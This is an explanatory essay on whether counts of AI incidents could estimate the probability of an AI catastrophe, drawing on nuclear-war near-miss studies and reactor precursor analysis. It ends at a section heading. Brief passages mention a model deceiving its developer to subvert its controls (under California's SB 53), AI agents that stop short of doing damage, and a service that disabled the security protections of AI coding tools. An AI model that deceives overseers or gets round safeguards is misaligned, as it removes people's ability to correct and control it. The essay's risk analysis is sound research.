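# Can AI incident records be counted to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe?

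## What a count of incidents would have to supply

An AI catastrophe is harm on a global scale in which artificial intelligence plays a central part, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every day. Those fires give them a frequency base, which is a set of past events they can count to calculate the probability of a future one. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there is no frequency base for one.

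The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is very weak evidence about its probability. General-purpose chatbots reached a mass public with ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. If catastrophes arrived at random at a steady rate, four years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year at the 95% level, which still allows an annual chance of roughly one in two. Researchers cannot measure the probability by experiment either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that extinction cannot be the endpoint of a controlled trial, and that if people fail to regain control during a period of observation, this does not establish that they have lost it permanently.

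Published probabilities therefore rest on arguments about future systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes them as personal judgments, made without a standard method, about matters such as the pace of AI development, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the quality of governance. The answers depend heavily on who gives them and what they assume. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert put the chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no date attached. The self-selected audience of a Harvard event answered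 nearly the same question with a median between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Asking more experts does not solve the problem, because experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate on (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

Small failures happen often enough to count, and if a known fraction of them would grow into a catastrophe, the count can be converted into a probability. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals have studied small failures for decades because their worst accidents are severe and rare. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) explains that the events that lead up to accidents far outnumber the accidents, so they provide richer data and less uncertain estimates. *Precursor-based hierarchical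 Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (Yang, Khan and Lye, 2013) applies the idea to oil spills. Researchers who study nuclear war have lists of false alarms and crises. Public databases now hold thousands of AI incidents, which raises the question of whether they could be used in a similar way.

### The terms, at a road junction

An incident is an event in which a system plays a part in harm or near harm, such as a turning car knocking down a cyclist at a road junction. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* is narrower. It uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard".

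A near miss could have led to the harm in question but stopped before it did. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light at a busy intersection and hits nobody. The only thing missing for a crash was a second car. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as a sequence of events that would have become an accident with one more event.

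A precursor is an event that completes part of a known sequence leading to an accident, possibly an early part. For example, a car's brakes might fail as it approaches a junction, but on an uphill stretch where it rolls to a stop anyway. Corcoran describes a serious accident as a precursor plus whatever makes matters worse, minus whatever would have contained them. A near miss is then a precursor that needed very little more to become a serious accident.

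Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm. At the junction, it is the number of cars that pass through in a year. For AI, it might be the number of conversations, miles driven, or runs of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Severity is the amount of harm, such as a bent bumper, a broken leg, or a death. A severity scale is a rule that assigns each event a level of severity.

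### From near misses to a probability

Suppose that near misses of one kind occur at an average rate of r per year, independently of one another. Suppose also that each has the same escalation probability q, the chance that it goes on to become a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is then

**P = 1 − exp(−rqT)**

Here exp(−rqT) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rqT. The expected number of catastrophes is rq per year and rqT over the whole period. The chance that none happens is exp(−rqT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rqT).

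The formula follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that arrive at random at a steady rate. The probability of exactly n near misses in T years is exp(−rT)(rT)ⁿ/n!, and the probability that none of those n escalates is (1 − q)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and summing over every possible n gives exp(−rqT), the probability that no near miss escalates in T years. Strictly, r should include the events that do escalate, but this makes a negligible difference when q is small. Reactor engineers use an expression of the same form. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses the frequency of reactor core damage given a fault, and how long the fault lasts, to calculate the probability that the fault ends in core damage.

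If r = 20 near misses a year and q = 1/1000, the product is 0.02, or one catastrophe every 50 years on average. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1.98% in any single year, 18% over ten years and 63% over fifty.

Nobody is likely to know either input that well. If r and q may each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the chance of catastrophe in one year looks like this:

| Near misses per year | q = 1/10,000 | q = 1/1000 | q = 1/100 |
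|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| r = 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| r = 200 | 2% | 18% | 86% |

The average wait for a catastrophe ranges from 5,000 years in one corner of the table to six months in the opposite corner. The figure of 2% appears three times, for very different worlds, including one where near misses are rare and dangerous and another where they are frequent and almost harmless.

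A forecaster's error may be larger than a factor of ten. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers spanned seven orders of magnitude.

Of the two inputs, q is harder to estimate, because near misses reveal little about it. The National Academy of Engineering recounts that insulating foam broke loose and struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed, and that NASA came to regard the strikes as normal. In 2003 a strike pierced the heat protection of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry. Even after sixty harmless strikes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of losing a shuttle would have been about one in twenty per strike. The Academy's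 report calls near misses inherently ambiguous, because each is evidence of danger, since it happened, and of safety, since no disaster followed.

Engineers avoid this problem by calculating q instead of waiting to observe it. They list the safeguards that still stood after the event and multiply the chances that each would have failed. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten give a q of 1/1000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme like this since 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes its first study, in which analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from nuclear plants covering 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. They used these to estimate the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about once in 435 years of running one reactor.

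### Six conditions

The formula gives a number for any r and q, but that number is usable only under six conditions: a fixed definition of the event, a known reporting probability, known exposure, comparable severity, shared causes, and rates that also apply to future systems.

Until a rule defines what counts as one event, r can take almost any value. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a fault in a plant's equipment is a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. For AI, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The catastrophe needs a definition just as much. In the Forecasting Research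 Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the probability that an incident escalates to the smaller event cannot be used for the larger one.

The reporting probability is the chance that an event is recorded. If a database lists 20 near misses a year and catches one in ten, then r is 200. A low reporting probability does little harm if it is known, but any uncertainty about it carries over in full to the estimate. Reactors are a favourable case because US law requires operators to report safety failures and inspectors work permanently at each plant. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

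Exposure comes in because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, a raw count mixes three things:

recorded events = reporting probability × exposure × events per unit of exposure

If the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled. An analyst who cannot separate them cannot tell whether a system has become more dangerous or is just being used more, and cannot project r forward when use is growing. Suppose there are 20 near misses in the first year, and the number doubles each year along with use. Over five years there would be 620 near misses, compared with 100 if use stayed constant. If q is 1/1000, the five-year chance of catastrophe would be 46% instead of 9.5%.

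Comparable severity matters because the formula gives every event the same q. Suppose 19 of the 20 near misses are trivial, each with a one in a million chance of escalating, and the last has a one in fifty chance. The average is still about 1/1000 and the answer is still 2% a year, but nearly all of the risk comes from one event. If the number of trivial events grows tenfold, the true risk hardly changes, but an analyst who keeps using the 1/1000 average reports a risk almost ten times as high. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a model from insurance that separates the number of events from the size of the loss in each. Such a model needs a severity scale that applies to both small and large events.

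The counted events must also share causes with the catastrophe. Parking scrapes are common, but they are poor evidence about head-on collisions caused by drunk drivers. The common-cause hypothesis is that minor and severe accidents arise from the same causes, and anyone who gives each minor event a q above zero has in effect assumed some version of it. Causes also affect the size of q. If a single fault can disable all three safeguards in the earlier example, the chance that they fail together may be close to one in ten, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. The National Academy of Engineering points out that precursor records can reveal when independence has been wrongly assumed, because linked failures occur together more often than independent ones would.

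Finally, r and q are estimated from past data, but T lies in the future. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, regulators required many changes to American reactors. Analysts still found 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, so the count had not fallen. Yet Sattison reports that the estimated frequency of severe core damage dropped to 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure, because systems were more reliable, protection had been added and failures were less closely linked. A forecast based on the rates of the 1970s would have been badly wrong within two years.

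That error was on the cautious side, but errors can as easily go the other way. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A record of past events covers only the first kind. Jackson and colleagues observe that reactor-style risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They add that improvements in AI capabilities can shift the probabilities suddenly. A forecast from past incidents therefore needs a separate argument that the next systems will fail in the same ways as the old ones, and at rates that can be predicted from them. That argument is fairly easy to make for reactors, since most of the plants running in one year were also running the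 year before.

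## How nuclear near misses become probabilities

Analysts have tried to turn near misses into probabilities for both nuclear war and reactor disasters. Those who study nuclear war work from a list of crises and false alarms, and must judge how close each one came to war. Reactor analysts have a model of each plant, which they use to calculate how close an event came to disaster, given the safety equipment that was still available.

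### Crises and false alarms

In the first 72 years of nuclear weapons there was one nuclear war, the Second World War, which suggests a rate of 1 in 72, or about 1.4% a year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, reject this estimate. When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no other country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The probability of nuclear war also changes with political conditions, and a count of wars leaves out the times when one nearly started.

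Their alternative is a model of how a nuclear war could begin. They define it as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, which includes wars much too small to be a global catastrophe. The model has 14 scenarios. In six of them, a state strikes first although it knows that it is not under nuclear attack. It may be fighting a conventional war, supporting one side in somebody else's war, or caught in a crisis without fighting, and the escalation may be deliberate or unintended. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and launches what it takes to be retaliation. The mistake might come from a technical fault, a military exercise or an accidental nuclear explosion. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

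**(threats per year × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs of attack per year × chance that a false belief leads to a strike)**

Each of the two terms in the sum is a rate of near misses, r, multiplied by the probability, q, that a near miss escalates. All four quantities tend to rise together, because in a tense period threats and some kinds of false alarm are more frequent and leaders are more likely to act on them.

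To help fill in the model, Baum and colleagues compiled a list of 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest of its kind. They did not calculate a probability, because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about this. They cite a 2014 study by Lewis and colleagues, which found that many incidents came quite close, and a 2017 study by Tertrais, which found that none since 1945 had.

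Accounts can differ on how close even a famous incident came to a nuclear launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and would have launched it if another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had not refused. According to others, Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing. The incident adds one to the count either way, but the probability that it would have escalated could be large or almost zero.

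### Multiplying the steps

The cryptographer Martin Hellman did put numbers on one path to war. In a 2008 paper he considered a crisis like the one over Cuba and split the path into steps:

**rate of full-scale war = initiating events per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃**

P₁ is the chance that an initiating event grows into a major crisis, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Hellman used history to estimate P₁ and the rate of initiating events. He cited three possible initiating events: the Cuban missile crisis, Ronald Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe. These gave a rate of 0.06 a year, and since one of the three became a major crisis, P₁ was 0.33. There are no historical frequencies for the last two steps. According to Baum and colleagues, Hellman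 let both P₂ and P₃ range from 0.1 to 0.5.

The product ranges from 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about one war in 5,000 years, to 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one in 200 years. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the two steps without data, and it may be too narrow. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recalls the lower limit for P₂ as 0.01, which would reduce the low estimate to one war in 50,000 years. Baum and colleagues add that the first two numbers should also have been ranges, since with slightly different luck there might have been one initiating event, or five.

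Splitting a path into steps helps only if each step has its own evidence. If three initiating events occurred in fifty years and one became a crisis, the estimated rate is still one crisis in fifty years, so the extra step adds no information. Hellman now prefers to estimate the rate of major crises directly, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

Hellman's chapter uses the Concorde airliner to show how separate evidence can help. In July 2000 a burst tyre ruptured a Concorde's fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde had had no fatal accidents before then, so by that measure it had looked perfectly safe. But its tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of the subsonic fleet, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of the remaining steps from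 fires on other aircraft. For nuclear war, Hellman suggests using war games that ended badly and cases where deterrence failed before nuclear weapons existed.

These are much weaker substitutes than fires on other aircraft. In 1999, for example, a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order that might have led to combat with Russian troops. Hellman proposes 50% as a first rough estimate of the chance that the British general would have obeyed, because one general in a sample of two thought the risk worth taking.

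Hellman's more recent estimate for the risk of a major nuclear war is about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He argues that the risk can't be as high as 10% a year, because the world would then have had only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving its 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He also considers 0.1% a year too low, because it would mean surviving for about a thousand years. At one major crisis every 66 years, the world would face about fifteen in that time, and he thinks at least one of them would likely end in nuclear war.

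The argument for the upper limit is sound if the risk has been roughly steady. The argument for the lower limit in effect assumes that a major crisis has at least about a one in fifteen chance of ending in nuclear war. That chance is the hardest thing to estimate, and someone who puts it at one in a hundred will not accept the argument.

### Sixteen close calls

A simpler method takes both r and q from the list. It uses a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that before any trials, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

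A list of 16 nuclear close calls between 1953 and 2022 covers 69 years. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a close call in the next year at (16 + 1)/(69 + 2), or about 24%. If each close call is a trial and none of the 16 led to a nuclear detonation, the same rule puts the chance that the next one does at (0 + 1)/(16 + 2), which is 1/18, or 5.6%. Multiplying the two gives a 1.3% chance per year of a close call that leads to a detonation. An informal version of this calculation from 2022 uses 5.8% instead of 5.6% and gets 1.4%, a difference too small to matter.

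The 16 near misses have almost no effect on the result. With a list of 60 instead of 16, the chance of a near miss in the next year rises to 61/71, and the chance that it escalates falls to 1/62. The product is 1.4%. With a list of four, it is 1.2%. Adding near misses that came to nothing raises the first chance and lowers the second by nearly the same proportion, so the product stays close to 1/71, or 1.4%. Laplace's rule gives that same figure for 69 years without a nuclear war if one ignores the near misses.

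The list can therefore improve the estimate only if q comes from another source. There are reasons to think q is lower than 5.6%. Accidents and weather used to confuse early-warning systems more easily, and today's operators know about a long history of false alarms. An annual risk ten times lower would be reasonable on those grounds, but the 16 events do not establish it.

The ratio of near misses to catastrophes could be taken from industry. Some safety studies find 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, others find 300 or 600, and one figure for unplanned maintenance is 3,000. Suppose the world has about one near miss a year for a global catastrophe, counting both nuclear crises and epidemics. If there is one catastrophe for every 100 near misses, the world has one catastrophe a century on average. At 1 in 50 the annual risk is 2%, and at 1 in 3,000 it is 0.03%.

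The usual reason for choosing 1 in 100 is that the kinds of near miss most likely to escalate will account for most of the danger. That would be reasonable if there were many kinds, because some would be bound to escalate that often. But there are only two, nuclear and biological, and both might be closer to 1 in 3,000. The rate of near misses is also uncertain, because it may have fallen since the Cold War or governments may have kept the recent ones secret. If there is between one near miss a decade and one a year, and the chance that each escalates is between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100, the highest estimate is 300 times the lowest.

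It is also unclear why a ratio from industry should apply to war. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, the idea that only chance separates near accidents from accidents goes back to the safety engineer Herbert Heinrich, who wrote about industrial workplaces in 1931. Such a ratio depends on what people in an industry choose to report as a near miss, and nobody has shown that the ratio of false missile warnings to nuclear wars is the same as the ratio of near misses to injuries in a workplace.

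### How reactor analysts calculate q

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each reactor event its own q, the probability that the event leads to reactor core damage. Core damage is far less severe than a global catastrophe. The losses it causes also vary and have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large accidents account for much of the total.

The Idaho National Laboratory first checks each of the plants' mandatory reports against a list of criteria, such as the failure of a safety system or the loss of power from the grid, and screens out about 85% of the reports. An analyst then assesses each remaining event with a computer model of the plant, which is built around event trees. A tree starts with something that disturbs the plant and branches at each safeguard, which may work or fail. Every path through the tree ends with the reactor either safe or damaged. The probability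 of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in damage is the conditional core damage probability, which is the q for that event.

On 10 August 2020, for example, a storm in Iowa with winds that may have peaked near 130 miles per hour struck the Duane Arnold nuclear plant and damaged all six of its connections to the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, but it still produced heat and needed power for cooling, which the plant's two diesel generators supplied. About ten hours later, debris from the storm clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer. Grid power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours. Nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged.

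The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) gives this event a conditional core damage probability of 8 in 10,000. It accounts for the main safeguards as follows.

| Safeguard | In the storm | In the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Six connections to the grid | All damaged | Certain to fail |
| Two diesel generators | Both ran | Might have failed |
| Two high-pressure systems that pump water into the reactor | Both started | Might have failed |
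| Portable pumps and generators | Not needed | Might have failed, at three times the rate of permanent equipment |

Analysts treat whatever failed as certain to fail, but they allow for the chance that whatever worked could have failed. Both generators ran throughout the storm, yet in the most dangerous path in the tree, both generators and both high-pressure water systems fail, and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. This path accounts for about 35% of the total. The analysts also allowed for failures with a shared cause. The storm that cut the power had also filled the cooling water with debris, so they raised the probability that both generators' strainers would clog together.

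The figure still depends partly on judgment. The portable equipment, which the NRC has required since 2012, lowers the result by about a factor of ten, but the analysts had little evidence of how reliably it works. Limited industry data suggested that portable generators fail to start three to ten times as often as permanent ones, and the analysts used three as their best estimate. They set the chance that operators would fail to connect the fire pump at one in ten, a deliberately cautious placeholder. NRC staff had presented a preliminary overall figure of 1 in 1,000 in *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, so the later revision was small by the standards of nuclear war estimates.

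When equipment is broken but nothing disturbs the plant, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, up to one year. The NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025) does this for a relief valve at the South Texas plant that could not be opened by hand for three years because of a loose electrical connection. The modeled increase was 0.56 in a million, below the precursor threshold of one in a million. This figure left out fires inside the plant, which the model did not cover, and other faults that overlapped with the broken valve. Fires added about 0.49 in a million and the overlapping faults about 1.4, which brought the total to about 2.5 in a million and made the fault a precursor.

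Because each event has its own q, analysts can add up the risk as well as count the events. In 2024 American plants filed 165 reports. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) states that 24 of these needed further analysis and nine were precursors, as was one fault that no plant had reported in this way. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors. Two of them, both losses of grid power, made up less than 3% of the count but about 65% of the total risk.

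The results can also be compared with what happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists every event with a q of at least 1 in 1,000 since the programme began. The highest value, 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant that disabled all the emergency core cooling of one reactor. The values of the 49 listed events from 1973 to 2002 add up to about 1.0, so if they are right, events like these would be expected to cause one accident with core damage. There was one in that period, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which the list omits because it did end in core damage. A single accident is a weak test, and just two events account for 0.7 of the total. But a total of 20, or of a hundredth, would have clearly shown that the values were wrong.

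### Whose probability?

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* objects that estimates of q for nuclear war are subjective and that nobody can settle which is right. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, went through the Cuban missile crisis with much the same information, but Kennedy put the odds at between one in three and one in two, and Bundy put them at one in a hundred. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. Some of the gap may arise because, in Hellman's account, Kennedy was talking about war and Bundy about a nuclear exchange.

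Experts who work through the steps one by one do not agree any better. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops at which 36 forecasters and specialists estimated how hypothetical crises with North Korea, Russia and China would escalate. For one of the Chinese crises, their probabilities of an all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis were repeated every second, the wait for such a war would be eleven seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Participants were on average 70% to 75% confident about which of sixteen possible paths an all-out war would follow, but in every crisis they were split among at least five paths. There was no consistent difference between specialists and forecasters.

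According to Brookings, Baum replies that a probability can be a degree of belief that people revise as evidence arrives, and need not be a frequency. Brookings agrees that this can help analysts discipline their own opinions, but denies that it reveals how likely a leader is to use a nuclear weapon. Hellman answers that even a crude estimate is useful, because a risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable, whereas at 1% a year a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war.

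Hellman is right that an estimate within a factor of ten would be useful, but the Carnegie results suggest that experts cannot yet provide one. Breaking the path into steps may still help, because people who disagree about the total probability can agree about where to intervene. At all three workshops, the participants' estimates gave fairly similar rankings of the steps where a small reduction would do the most good.

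### Luck or working safeguards

A long list of near misses is ambiguous in the same way as a single one. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* describes two readings. Either war could easily have started several times and the world was lucky, or mistakes are common but very rarely turn into a war.

The details of an incident can suggest whether safety checks or luck prevented a disaster. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. It had detected the rising moon, which officers worked out when no other system raised an alarm. Rethink Priorities notes that many false alarms ended in a similar way, which is weak evidence that the checks work. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. One of them completed three of its four arming steps, and a declassified report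 found that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. That outcome was much closer to luck, although an accidental explosion on American soil would not necessarily have led to war.

If the incidents are independent and equally dangerous, their number is also evidence about q. If q were one in ten, the chance that 16 near misses all came to nothing would be 19%. If q were one in a thousand, it would be 98%. The record therefore favours the lower value by about five to one, which is too little to change a firm opinion. With 60 near misses, the ratio would be about 500 to one. But a list of 60 is bound to mix serious crises with false alarms that lasted a few minutes, and harmless false alarms, however many, are not evidence of how a serious crisis would end.

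Reactor analysts take the failure rates of the Iowa plant's generators from many other starts and tests, so they do not have to decide whether the plant was lucky on the day of the storm.

### What survivors can observe

The absence of a nuclear war is also limited reassurance, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count near misses. Baum and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably higher than the historical record suggests.

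If a thousand worlds each went through 16 near misses, and every near miss had a one in ten chance of causing human extinction, about 185 of the worlds would survive. In a thousand safer worlds, where the chance was one in a thousand, about 984 would survive. Historians in every surviving world would find the same record of 16 near misses and no extinction. If they reason that they could not have found anything else, the record does not help them tell which kind of world they live in. They might instead count their own survival as evidence, and because survival is much more likely in a safer world, the odds would again be about five to one in favor of living in one.

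The problem applies only to wars that would leave no observers. A nuclear war that destroyed a few cities would leave survivors to record it, so the absence of such wars since 1945 is real evidence about the probability of wars of that size. Our survival may also need no special explanation. If each near miss has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, a world with 50 near misses still has about a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The problem doesn't arise for reactors, because core damage at one plant leaves many people alive to investigate it.

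### Why the reactor count is stronger

The reactor count depends on safeguards that exist in many copies, such as the diesel generators that dozens of plants have and test regularly. The safeguards against nuclear war include a leader's judgment in a crisis, which cannot be tested in advance and changes with the leader and the crisis. Reactor safety also depends on people's decisions, but mostly in practised tasks with written procedures. Analysts of the Iowa storm estimated a one in a thousand chance that operators would fail to bypass a clogged strainer, using a standard method that others can check.

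Reactor analysts also know more about their events. Plants must report them, other analysts review each calculation, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment before a precursor is final. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of all precursors. By contrast, the nuclear torpedo incident off Cuba became public only after forty years, and other incidents may still be secret.

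In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a method fairly close to the reactor one to estimate the yearly probability that a false alarm would lead to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In the American system, an alarm automatically triggers a conference of officers. They can refer it to a second conference to assess the threat, which can refer it to a third that includes the president. The estimate multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance of passing each stage and the chance that the last one ends in a launch. False alarms have been common enough to count, but no president has ever ordered a launch because of one, so there are no such launches from which to estimate the final probability. Rethink Priorities reports the result as a median of 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range.

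## What the AI databases record

Anyone counting AI failures has to start mostly from news reports, whereas reactor analysts start from reports that plants must file by law. Three public databases collect accounts of harm involving AI, and a fourth project classifies the entries in one of them.

### How an event gets in

Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Someone submits a news story, court filing or other public document, and an editor checks whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm, or nearly did. The editor also considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls each document a report, and the editors group all reports about one event under one numbered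 incident. The entries summarise public allegations, and the editors do not rule on whether they are true.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports, on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). On 21 September 2026 the newest entry on its front page was number 1697. The database probably held somewhat fewer incidents than that, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate entries.

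The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*) uses software instead of editors. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and each group gets the most common label among its articles. On 2 November 2026 *AIM* listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the daily number as around 10 in one place and 30 in another, or about 3,650 to 11,000 a year.

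AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is an independent repository that accepts submissions from the public. It has a wider remit than the other two databases, since it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These counts were taken after duplicates were removed, so they may understate how many such incidents each database held.

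The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language-model pipeline to classify every AIID entry by cause, type and severity of harm, and risk level under the EU's AI Act. It collects no events of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count every event twice.

### Five hard cases

The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, which may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if it kills someone or does other serious harm. It is a disaster if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A disaster can be local, so even the highest category includes events far smaller than a global catastrophe. Near misses count as hazards, the OECD's term for potential dangers.

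The AIID counts near misses as incidents. It uses "issue" for a danger that has not yet produced an event, such as a type of model's vulnerability to attack, shown in a research paper. A "variant" is a new event that involves the same system as an incident already in the database and has similar causes and harm. AIAAIC's definition of an incident covers sudden events that become public, take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or might cause harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

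The table applies these definitions to five cases. The AIID has published rules for all five, while the other two columns are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes an offensive remark | Incident only if something more follows, such as psychological injury | Incident if it is hate speech or harms someone's health or reputation | Probably, if it causes a public controversy |
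| A criminal uses a deepfake in a scam | Incident, even if a bank employee stops the payment | Incident if the victim loses money, hazard if the payment fails | Yes, if it becomes public |
| A driver-assistance system contributes to a crash | Incident | Incident, and a serious one if somebody dies | Yes, if it becomes public |
| An AI agent stops short of doing damage | Incident if an outsider stopped it, but usually not if its own safeguard did | Hazard | Possibly, if it becomes public |
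| A safety test elicits bad output | At most an issue | Hazard, if the same behaviour could plausibly cause harm in use | Probably not |

The rule for the agent matters most for estimating the probability of catastrophe. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which is a near miss. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count as one. This is sensible for an archive of harm, which would otherwise fill up with cases of safeguards working. But reactor analysts learn a great deal from such cases, including the Iowa storm, in which the plant's own generators worked throughout. The AIID would usually leave out a comparable AI event.

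The databases also omit failures in safety tests, although developers use these tests to look for the most dangerous behaviour. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has a similar exclusion. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the law requires a company to report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The rule does not apply if the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out. Excluding tests makes sense because a tester may try thousands of artificial situations to provoke one bad response, and counting each success would measure the tester's effort.

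A count of hazards in the OECD monitor seems to be mostly a count of announcements and warnings, although hazards should be the best place to find near misses. This is based on a small sample, the sixteen newest entries at the end of October 2026. Six of them were hazards, and in five of those nothing had yet gone wrong. The five were Poland's purchase of military drones, North Korea's plan to put AI in its own drones, a Dutch regulator's warning about debt collectors, Elon Musk's warning about future thefts by AI agents, and Google's launch of a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The sixth was a service that had disabled the security protections of AI coding tools at 12 organisations, which is at least a failure of safeguards. The incident label is not reliable either. The models applied it to an experiment in which an AI agent guided a needle into the brain of a live mouse,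 although nobody reported any harm.

### What counts as one event

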